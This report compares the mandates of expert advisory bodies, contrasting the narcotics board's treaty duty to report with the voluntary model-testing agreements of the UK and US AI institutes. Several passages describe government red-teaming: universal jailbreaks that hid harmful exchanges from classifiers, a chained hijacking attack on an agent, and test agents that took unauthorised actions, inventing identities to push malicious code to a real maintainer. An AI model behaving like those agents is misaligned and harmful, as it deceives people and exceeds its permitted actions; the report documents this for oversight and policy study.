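# How to mandate expert bodies that advise governments but cannot bind them

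## What these bodies are and what a mandate settles

An advisory expert body is a technical body that reports findings to a political organ (a government, a parliament or a council of states) but cannot order that organ or anyone else to act. A finding is a statement of fact or of compliance, such as that a country's morphine figures are inconsistent or that an AI model will help a novice write working malware. The recipient decides what to do about it. This report covers bodies that also check particular governments or companies, every year or with each new model, against a rule or against what those parties claim about themselves.

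A regulator can turn its own findings into rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in the United States crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where the leading companies share details of their models with the government because they agreed to. An ordinary scientific committee, by contrast, can do its work without monitoring anybody, as with the report on AI risks that President Donald Trump has commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

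An advisory body can work much like a court, except that a court's judgment binds the parties. The International Narcotics Control Board's *Mandate and Functions* describes the Board, which monitors states under the UN drug treaties, as "independent and quasi-judicial". The label partly fits, because the Board asks a government to explain an apparent violation, weighs the answer and proposes a remedy. But its last resort is to recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with the offender, and they may decline.

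### The narcotics board and the two AI institutes

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB, or the Board) was created in 1968 and had predecessors going back to the League of Nations. Its mandate comes from three treaties, from 1961, 1971 and 1988. The first consolidated half a century of narcotics agreements, as the law professor Boister recounts in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), which the parties amended in 1972, the UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Board's thirteen members for five-year terms. Three come from a list that the World Health Organization draws up and ten from names that governments put forward. The Board monitors governments, including those that never joined the treaty, because Article 13 requires it to examine whether "a Party or any other State" has complied. It reports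 every year to the Council through the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the Council's drug policy commission.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023, after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier that year, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It tests advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, both before and after release. Ministers decide its mandate. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in a speech in Munich on 14 February 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech in the accompanying release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. (The OECD entry dates the renaming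 to January 2025, but the government's release is the better authority.) The institute reports to ministers and, recently, directly to the Prime Minister. Its two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Cabinet Office houses the institute. It announced on 22 July 2026, in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that it would take over responsibility for the institute from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose functions the Prime Minister was dividing among other ministries. The announcement gives no date for the transfer, and the web page on which de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter still named the old department four months later. That page is probably out of date, because the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in September,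 in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American counterpart began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Its consortium of companies, universities and other organisations dates from 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role more or less unchanged. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers and works with industry on voluntary standards. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super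 Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of a directive reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI here means the body under all three names.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to Associated Press figures. It monitors only companies that have signed up, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, which made agreements on testing before release in May 2026 (ABC Color, *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA*, 2026). CAISI formally reports within the Commerce Department, but in practice this has begun to change. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three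 senior CAISI officials to the White House, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report there informally.

### The six elements

A mandate is the treaty, statute or ministerial decision that sets a body's task, its powers and the organ it reports to. It needs to settle six things. If the drafters leave one out, the government of the day will decide it and may change that decision the following year.

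A mandate first settles the body's task. The Board examines the statistics that governments submit and determines whether those governments have complied, and the parties would have to amend the treaty to take that task away. Ministers set UK AISI's task by announcement. Kyle insisted in 2025 that the institute's work would not change with its name, and he may well have been right, but he could have announced a change to the work in the same speech.

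A mandate also settles what information the body may see and whether anyone may refuse to provide it. It can impose a duty to report, which legally obliges the monitored party to send the body specified information. It can go further and grant an inspection power, which lets the body enter, test, question or take records without that party's consent. Or it can leave access to agreement. The Board relies on a duty to report. Governments must send it estimates of the drugs they need and statistics on what they made, traded and used, and it may require more information to complete or explain those figures. It cannot visit uninvited and arranges its missions with the government concerned. Even a treaty body with strong rights to data can face gaps in what it may examine. Article 13 of the United Nations treaty bars the Board from questioning statistics on drugs for "special purposes", meaning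 stocks that a government holds for its own special needs and for exceptional circumstances.

The two AI institutes can examine only what others let them see. CAISI depends on developers for access. UK AISI has also depended on a foreign government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute resumed testing frontier models in October 2026, after the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States.

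Appointment and tenure determine who writes a finding and who can remove them for it. Board members serve five-year terms. CAISI's director in April 2026 held the post for only days before the administration fired him. A government that cannot dismiss an expert can still withhold money and staff from the office. The UN General Assembly decides how to meet the Board's expenses, so no single government under scrutiny controls its funding. The AI institutes are funded by the governments that receive their findings, and can share people with them too. Jade Leung, UK AISI's vice-chair, is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce that drives the government's AI strategy. A body with a mandate to test every major model can test only a handful if that is all its budget covers.

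The right to publish matters most when a finding is unwelcome. The Board issues an annual report, and if it disagrees with a government about how much of a drug that country needs, it may publish its own estimate under Article 12, even if the government objects. UK AISI published its letter of 29 November a day later because the Prime Minister asked it to (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A Prime Minister who found the letter unwelcome might not have asked. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026.

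Finally, a mandate settles what the recipient must do with a finding. It can impose a duty to respond, which obliges the political organ to answer publicly, usually by a deadline, but not to agree. Without that duty, a response depends on the recipient's interest in the matter. Burnham put UK AISI's conclusion before a parliamentary committee the day after the date on the letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' judgement that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a finding in the strict sense because it obliged nobody to do anything, and Burnham took it up by choice.

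### Assessing evidence, verifying compliance, recommending policy

People often speak of expert advice as one activity. It covers at least three, and each needs its own kind of access.

Assessing evidence means judging what existing research and data show. The World Health Organization does this under Article 3 of the 1961 treaty. When someone proposes a new substance for control, the organisation considers whether it is liable to abuse and ill effects similar to those of drugs already on the lists. It reports its finding to the Commission, which may then add the substance. Competent scientists anywhere can study a chemical if they have the literature, the information submitted with the proposal, and enough time, so no government has to let them inspect its records.

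Verifying compliance means using evidence that a party does not wholly control to check its claim that it followed a rule. The literature is of little help here. Suppose a developer claims that its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, books flights safely. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether the agent booked the right flight, and that this can hide a huge mistake in the steps along the way. To find the mistake, an evaluator needs the record of every step. If the developer keeps that record and hands over only the final result, the evaluator cannot verify the developer's claim.

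To recommend policy, the evaluator needs to know the consequences of acting. When the Board considers recommending that countries stop exporting drugs to a government that has breached the treaty, it has to know how much the country's hospitals hold and where else they could buy, because the treaty also charges the Board with keeping drugs available for medicine. Much of that knowledge comes from officials, who will talk more freely to an adviser than to an inspector.

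One body can do all of this work. The International Narcotics Control Board checks compliance and recommends remedies. It also assesses whether chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs belong under international control, a job comparable to the World Health Organization's under the 1961 treaty. UK AISI, which mainly does testing, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Problems arise when drafters grant access for one task and then ask for another. A panel with good access to published research but no right to records can tell a minister what scientists know about a hazard, but if it is asked to certify that a company has the hazard under control, it will have to rely largely on the company's word.

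### Four views on how much power to grant

Most of the disagreement about these mandates concerns access and power, and it runs from least compulsion to most:

- Voluntary agreement: the body should see what the monitored parties agree to show it, because willing partners share more, and sooner, than reluctant ones.
- Duty to report: the law should oblige those parties to send specified information, while the body itself can neither enter their premises nor give them orders.
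- Inspection power: the body should be able to enter, test, question and take records without consent, because a party with something to hide will leave it out of its report.
- Power to decide: the body should be able to forbid or halt an activity, because governments and companies can ignore mere findings.

Anyone who adopts the last view wants a regulator rather than an adviser. The other three views leave the decision with the political organ. The Board is the existing example of a duty to report, though its country missions depend on consent. The two AI institutes are the existing examples of voluntary agreement.

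Supporters of these views disagree on five points. The first is whether a body keeps its access when no law requires it, or loses it once a test becomes inconvenient. The second is how much access verification requires. If outside testing of a finished model is enough, the case for inspection is much weaker. The third is what keeps a body independent of the people who fund it, appoint it and read its findings. The fourth is how far it may interpret the rules it monitors, since reading a vague rule strictly in a sense creates a new one. The fifth is whether findings that bind nobody change what governments decide.

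## The case for access by voluntary agreement

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave the fullest defence of voluntary access when MPs on the Business and Trade Committee questioned him on 8 July 2026. One of them, Charlie Maynard, pointed out that UK AISI has no legal authority to make companies hand over their models before release. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Narayan replied that what mattered was whether Britain could test the models, and it could. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained access before release by passing a law. He said Britain was the only country besides the United States that could test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it got this access through "capability, not statute", by building a team that the companies wanted to work with. On this argument, supporters of a law need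 to show that it would work better than voluntary agreement.

In August he told Sandle, a Reuters reporter, that the government would look at regulation if that came to seem the better option, and that he cared about outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

Part of this case applies only to Britain. Narayan told the committee that none of the three companies is incorporated in the country or trains its models there. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent is American.) Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching there late or not at all. The United States could compel all of these companies but has chosen not to. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, and the government hopes companies will voluntarily improve their products in response to what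 CAISI learns.

### How the agreements work

Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised UK AISI access to their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Later arrangements are more formal. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then UK AISI's director, mentions memoranda of understanding between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all with commitments to work with the institute. (A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do, which courts do not normally enforce.) Google DeepMind agreed to a research partnership in late 2025, and the institute announced another with Microsoft in May 2026.

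The American institute signed its first two memoranda, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Their central term is access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five of the largest American developers now take part, and that CAISI had by then renegotiated the first two deals to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

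NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the official release on the May agreements, states that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a tester learns little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if the model refuses to discuss them. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part. Experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models.

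The developers have published more detail than either government. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company lists what it gave UK AISI for tests of its defences against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- versions of its models without certain guardrails;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests.

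OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that testers could examine one part of the defences at a time. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

President Trump added a second American route by executive order in June 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a developer may first ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other security officials. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days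 before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft order had allowed 90 days. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework at the start of August.

Results go first to the evaluators and the developer. Narayan told the committee that UK AISI also shares what it learns with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. The American order allows officials to pass assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate". The public sees what the institute chooses to publish and what the developer puts in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

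Developers can ask for a good deal of secrecy. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that access under the order comes with "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far these requirements reach.

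A developer that declines to give access breaks no law. The American order does not require companies to obtain a licence or clearance before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic could reportedly withhold new models from UK AISI in September 2026 (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Narayan conceded to Maynard that Britain cannot stop the release of a model that worries the testers either.

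### What the testing has produced

UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Beaumont writes that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal one works across many such requests. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI in the 2025 work. Some led it to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

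CAISI's best documented find was a pair of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

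Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more consequential example, in which government testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that one trick.

The most quoted number, a roughly 40-fold increase in the effort needed to break a system's defences, comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts tested the defences of two leading systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. They broke the first in 10 minutes, using a vulnerability that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

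That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and basic tricks that anyone could find still worked on some recent ones. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. Government testing contributed to that work, though nobody has measured how much. The accounts of successful fixes come from companies and institutes that all want the arrangement to look good, but they are specific enough to establish that testers with voluntary access have found serious flaws and that developers have repaired them.

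Some results are less favourable to the developers. In July 2026 UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

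### Candour

The developers' main argument is that cooperation lets testers examine a model more thoroughly than a formal examination would. Anthropic gave government testers a list of known weaknesses and its criteria for judging requests harmful, and reports that this let them focus on valuable targets "rather than searching blindly". It also showed them the scores its classifiers gave each attempt, so that they could tell when an attack was getting closer to succeeding. OpenAI argues that continuing work can yield more than a single evaluation before release. The companies gain expertise in return. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points to the institutes' access to national security information, which a private testing firm would struggle to match.

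The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic show that willing companies share a lot. A legal duty might discourage this, because a company that has to answer to an inspector will ask its lawyers what it must disclose, and lawyers rarely volunteer a list of known weaknesses. But neither company claims that it would have shared less under a law, and their accounts don't show what they would do if they had to share a minimum and could still offer more.

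The public has to take private candour on trust. The Trends Report does not name the models whose defences it compares, so a reader cannot tell which company had the 10-minute safeguard. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) has had difficulties too. On 7 September 2026 it complained to UK AISI's director that its July request for a meeting, which it needed to finish an inquiry, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

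UK AISI says it keeps details of its high-risk tests secret because they could help people misuse the models. That risk justifies withholding a working jailbreak, but it hardly justifies withholding the name of a company whose weak safeguard has since been fixed. The institute does publish some results by name, including those on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities and those from the July tests. CAISI's silence since it stopped publishing research is harder to defend on these grounds.

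Companies want to hear about flaws they can fix in a day. UK AISI's director gave a similar explanation in March 2025, saying that developers share models because they want insight into dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That motive weakens when a test might show that the release of a profitable model should be delayed by six months. Nearly all the published successes involve flaws that were quick to fix, so they are weak evidence of how candid companies would be when a finding could delay a release.

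### Speed

Agreements can start quickly. Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework, and they finished about on time. By contrast, bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis had made no progress by May 2026. Testing can also be quick. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts cited the findings widely.

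Maynard objected that the developers' timetable leaves UK AISI too little time to finish testing. He told Narayan that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its work on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results from "a compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. He said the results were in the developers' own documents and offered the committee more detail on what he called a "pretty full set" of evaluations.

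Both men could be right, since an institute can run many tests on a model without testing the version that the public will use. The reply leaves out that a developer working under an agreement decides when testing ends, because it decides when to release. The American framework has the same weakness. Its 30 days are a maximum, so a company that hands over a model two days before sending it to its partners has kept to the terms. A law could set a minimum, and on this point the critics have the stronger argument.

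### Recruitment

Few people can find a new way through the defences of an advanced AI model, and most of them could work for the companies that build those models. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as "a startup in the government", with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers and access to models before release. Its leaders include a former Google DeepMind researcher and the former head of OpenAI's governance team. It can offer researchers who would earn more elsewhere the chance to work closely with unreleased models. Narayan says this effect is self-reinforcing, because good staff persuade companies to share models. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said of the American agreement that CAISI's technical,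 scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

However, when an institute hires from the industry, its examiners may have worked for the companies they examine, and may hope to again. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as Prime Minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Their former employees are better placed to mark it than the companies are, but they are not fully independent. Their ties to the industry can also raise political suspicion. Collin Burns, the CAISI director whom the administration fired in April 2026, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the post, but White House officials were reportedly still worried about his ties to the company.

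The usual reply, that a government without such people would depend on the companies even more, is fair. It is a reason to fund these institutes generously, but it does little to show that access should stay voluntary. A body with legal powers could hire the same researchers, pay them the same salaries and offer them at least as much access.

### Flexibility

In its release on the May agreements, NIST describes them as drafted with "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". OpenAI's earlier work with CAISI shows this flexibility in practice. The two had worked together for about a year on what models could do in fields such as cyber attack and biology, and in July 2025 they extended the work to the security of agents without having to wait for a legislature to define an agent.

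eWEEK notes that any British legal requirement would need to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to run programs. The July tests suggest that this choice could matter a lot, because the dangerous behaviour came from agents that could reach the internet. If Parliament had written a testing law in 2023 around models that answer questions, testers might now have a legal right to examine those models but not the more worrying agents built on them.

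Because voluntary terms are easy to change, they can be weakened as well as improved. The administration renegotiated the 2024 agreements to suit its own directives, and a later one could do so again. Britain is more exposed because another government has a say. Researchers told MPs in July 2026 that the country cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Narayan himself called Britain's ability to obtain models "very tenuous".

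He replies that a statute would not remove the dependence, because British law cannot control capable open models from China, which anyone can download. He therefore wants the country to prepare for dangerous models as well as test them. Ministers add that existing law already covers much of what AI does once people use it. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough, Narayan cited those laws and new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). But rules on use do little about the incidents of July 2026, when agents reached real people and systems during testing.

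A law could also establish the right to test and let the testers choose their methods, which would address most of the worry about rigid definitions. OpenAI has moved partway towards this, arguing in a statement on state and federal law that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a strengthened CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime set out in legislation.

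## The case for a duty to report: how the narcotics board checks governments

International drug control began with the Hague Convention of 1912, which laid down principles for governments but created no machinery to put them into effect. According to Krishnamoorthy (1962), who represented the Board's predecessor at the conference that drafted the 1961 treaty, the Geneva Convention of 1925 then turned voluntary control into a legal obligation. But the forecasts of drug needs that governments submitted under it were not binding, so Krishnamoorthy considered them "not of much value". A further convention in 1931 made the forecasts binding once a panel of experts had approved them. INCB today runs a system descended from that one.

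The argument for a duty to report follows from this history. If the law fixes what a monitored party must send, on which form and by what date, the party cannot lawfully stop sending it in a year when the numbers look bad. Many more governments will also accept monitoring if the expert body gives no orders. INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025) reports that 186 states have joined the amended 1961 treaty. Most of them would probably not join a body that could fine them or close their factories.

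### Estimates of need

Each year, under Article 19 of the United Nations treaty, a government must send the Board its estimates for the year ahead. For each drug, it estimates how much the country will consume for medicine and science, how much its factories will turn into other drugs, how much the country plans to hold in stock on 31 December and how much it will add to the government's special stocks. If the country grows opium poppies, the government also reports where the fields are, how large they are and how much opium it expects. If factories there make synthetic drugs, it reports how many there are and how much it expects each to produce.

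The government must also tell the Board how it worked out the quantities, which can matter more than the quantities themselves. Suppose a government estimates that it needs 40 kg of morphine. An examiner can learn very little from that number alone. But if the government explains that it added 5% to last year's sales, and the examiner knows that hospitals there ran out of morphine last year, the examiner can see that they will probably run out again.

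Once the Board has the information it needs, it confirms the estimate, or amends it if the government agrees. If a government files nothing, the Board sets the estimate itself, with the government's help where possible. INCB reports that 33 countries operated on such estimates in 2024. The Board sets them so that these countries can keep importing medicines. This seems sensible, because patients would otherwise suffer when an official failed to return a form. The estimate may well be poor, though, because the Board knows less about a country's hospitals than the health ministry should.

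The estimates matter because Article 31 requires exporting countries to keep their sales to any country within that country's total estimates, plus whatever it intends to re-export. So a government that never joined the treaty still needs a figure on the Board's list to buy morphine from one that did. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) attributes the success of the estimates system to this reach beyond the treaty's members.

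A government can raise its estimate during the year by filing a supplementary one, but it must explain the change to the Board. Such revisions soften the limit a good deal, since a country about to exceed its estimate can ask for a higher one. But hospitals cannot forecast an earthquake or an epidemic, and health ministries would soon stop supporting a limit that nobody could adjust.

The 1931 convention gave the estimates to a separate panel, while the older Permanent Central Opium Board checked what governments did afterwards. Krishnamoorthy gives several reasons for this split, most of them legal, but also the objection in principle that it would have been unusual for the same body to establish estimates and then supervise their execution. By 1961 few people still objected. Three of the panel's four members already sat on the older board, and one secretariat served both, so the drafters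 merged them. The objection still has some force, because a body that has confirmed an estimate will be reluctant to find that the estimate was wrong.

### Returns on what happened

Article 20 requires governments to report what happened as well as what they forecast in their estimates. By 30 June each government must send statistics for the previous year on the drugs the country produced, manufactured, consumed and used to make other drugs, the drugs it seized, and the stocks it held on 31 December. Governments must report imports and exports within a month of the end of each quarter.

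The Board can check trade far better than anything else, because two governments report every shipment. Suppose country A reports exporting 12 kg of morphine to country B between April and June, and B reports importing 9 kg. B cannot remove the gap by adjusting its own books unless it also persuades A to adjust A's. A consignment may have left A in June and reached B in July, a clerk may have misplaced a decimal point, or somebody may have stolen 3 kg at the port. The Board cannot tell which from the mismatch alone, but Article 13 lets it require more information from both governments.

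Each shipment must also be documented. The importing country's authorities issue an authorisation, and the exporting country's authorities must verify that it is genuine before they let the drugs leave. Krishnamoorthy describes the 1931 version of the arrangement as "a centralized system of world accountancy". The arrangement is verification in the strict sense, because the Board gets its evidence against one country from another, without sending anyone to either.

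In 2024 the Board contacted 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports of narcotic drugs during the previous year. It reports that six had replied by 1 November. About a quarter of governments had also sent no annual narcotics statistics for 2023 by that date. The duty to report makes silence a breach, which gives the Board grounds to keep asking, but it does not guarantee a reply.

Copying this system for AI developers would require a second party to report on the same facts. When a developer states that its safeguards passed an internal test, no trading partner files a matching return. The companies that rent it computing power could report how much they sold, which might confirm the size of a training run but would not show whether the model is safe. A duty to report would still force the developer to put its claims in writing, on a form it did not design, but most of those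 claims would have only one source.

Companies may also object that compulsory reports would expose commercial secrets. The 1925 convention dealt with a similar worry by forbidding the Permanent Central Opium Board to publish information in a way that helped speculators or injured legitimate commerce. A modern statute could easily adopt the same rule.

### The annual limit, worked through

Most domestic figures in drug control also have only one source. No foreign government reports how much morphine a country's hospitals used. But the Board can test whether a government's figures are consistent with each other, using the calculation in Article 21. Under that article, a country must not manufacture and import more of a drug in a year than it can account for. The figures below are invented.

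| What the country did | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Consumed for medicine and science | 80 |
| Used to make other drugs | 20 |
| Exported | 10 |
| Added to stock, up to the level in its estimate | 5 |
| **Limit on manufacture plus imports** | **115** |
| Manufactured and imported | 130 |
| **Excess** | **15** |

The Board counts most of these entries only up to the country's estimates. If the government had estimated consumption at 70 kg, the Board would add 70 to the sum even though the country consumed 80. The limit would drop to 105 kg and the excess would rise to 25 kg. The Board also subtracts any drugs that the police seized and then released for medical use, because they met part of the country's need without anyone making or importing more.

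The return on stocks helps to trace the 15 kg. Suppose wholesalers and manufacturers began the year with 30 kg and planned to end it with 35 kg. If nothing has gone astray, they should hold 50 kg on 31 December, which is the 30 kg they started with plus the 130 kg that came in, minus the 110 kg that went out. A declared stock of 50 kg would mean that the country had bought or made too much, while a declared stock of 35 kg would mean that 15 kg was missing.

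*Annex A INCB definitions* limits the definition of stocks to drugs that manufacturers and wholesalers hold in reserve on 31 December. Drugs on a pharmacy's shelf do not count, because the treaty treats a drug as consumed once it reaches a retailer, a hospital or a laboratory.

If the Board establishes the excess, the 15 kg is deducted the following year from both the country's total estimates and the amount it may manufacture and import. Suppose the country again expects to consume 80 kg and use 20 kg to make other drugs, with nothing added to stock. Its estimates would normally total 100 kg, but they now total 85 kg. It has to use up its surplus before acquiring more. Article 21 deducts only excess that remains at the end of the year, so the rule works much better against overstocking than against theft, where the drugs are gone and the Board has to inquire into what happened.

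### When a finding stops trade

An excess of this kind does not by itself stop exports to the country. Article 21 of the United Nations treaty has a separate test for that, based only on what other countries have sent.

In the invented country's second year, the Board starts with total estimates of 100 kg, adds the 10 kg that the country has exported, and subtracts the previous year's excess of 15 kg, which gives 95 kg. If the quarterly returns show in September that other countries have already sent it 97 kg, the Board may notify the states that it thinks should know. Any party that receives the notice must refuse to authorise further exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year.

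If the country had instead made 60 kg at home and imported 50, it would have acquired 110 kg when it was entitled to 95, and the Board would deduct the difference the next year. But its imports would be well below the threshold, so other countries could keep selling to it.

Exports to a country under an export stop can resume if it files a supplementary estimate that covers both the amount it has over-imported and whatever more it needs. In exceptional cases, the exporting government can also allow a shipment that it considers essential for treating the sick, and the Board cannot veto that decision.

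Formally, the Board has reported a fact, that 97 is more than 95, rather than given an order. The parties had already agreed in the treaty what they would do when told this. Krishnamoorthy stresses that the export stop in the 1931 convention, the forerunner of this one, was "not a mere recommendation". For anyone drafting a mandate, the most useful idea in the treaty is probably that experts can make findings with a definite legal effect without giving governments orders.

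The 1931 convention required the old board to notify every party immediately, whereas today's Board "may" notify those it selects. It can therefore spare a country that has obviously made a clerical error, and its hospitals, the trouble of an export stop. But this discretion also gives a government that wants to avoid an export stop a reason to lobby the Board, which it wouldn't have if notices were automatic.

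The Board comes closest to giving orders on opium, under Article 21 bis, which the parties added in 1972. People who cite the Board as a body that only reports tend to omit this article. Under it, the Board may find that a country has failed to keep its opium to licit purposes and that a significant amount has reached traffickers. The government has a month to explain. The Board can then deduct all or part of that amount from what the country may produce in a later year, effective 90 days after it notifies the government. It must consider the circumstances and any new controls the country has adopted, which takes much more judgement than subtracting one figure from another.

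A treaty consequence of this kind suits rules that set measurable limits, such as a number of kilograms. The parties could agree to it because they could see beforehand what would trigger it. It would be much harder to attach an automatic ban to a finding that a government's drug policy is inadequate, or that an AI company's safeguards are weak, because the parties would be agreeing to whatever the experts later decided "inadequate" or "weak" meant.

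### Article 14, step by step

For more serious failures the Board has Article 14. It must have objective reasons to believe that a failure to carry out the treaty is seriously endangering the treaty's aims. It can then take these steps:

1. Propose confidential consultations with the government.
2. Ask the government for an explanation, also in confidence. (The Board can start here if it prefers.)
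3. Call on the government to adopt remedial measures.
4. Bring the matter to the attention of the treaty's parties, the Economic and Social Council and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, if the explanation was unsatisfactory or the government failed to act.
5. Recommend that the parties stop importing drugs from the country, exporting drugs to it, or both, for a fixed period or until the Board is satisfied.

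Keeping a case confidential at first gives the government a reason to cooperate, because it can fix the problem before other countries hear about it. But if the treaty's aims are in serious danger and nothing else has resolved the matter, Article 14 requires the Board to tell the parties. The Council may then take the case to the General Assembly.

A country can also become a major centre of trafficking without breaking the treaty. The Board may then propose consultations, but this part of the article gives it no right to demand an explanation. If the situation is serious enough to need international action, the Board can bring it to the other parties. Under Article 14 bis, the Board can also recommend, with the government's agreement, that UN bodies give the country technical or financial help, either alongside these steps or instead of them.

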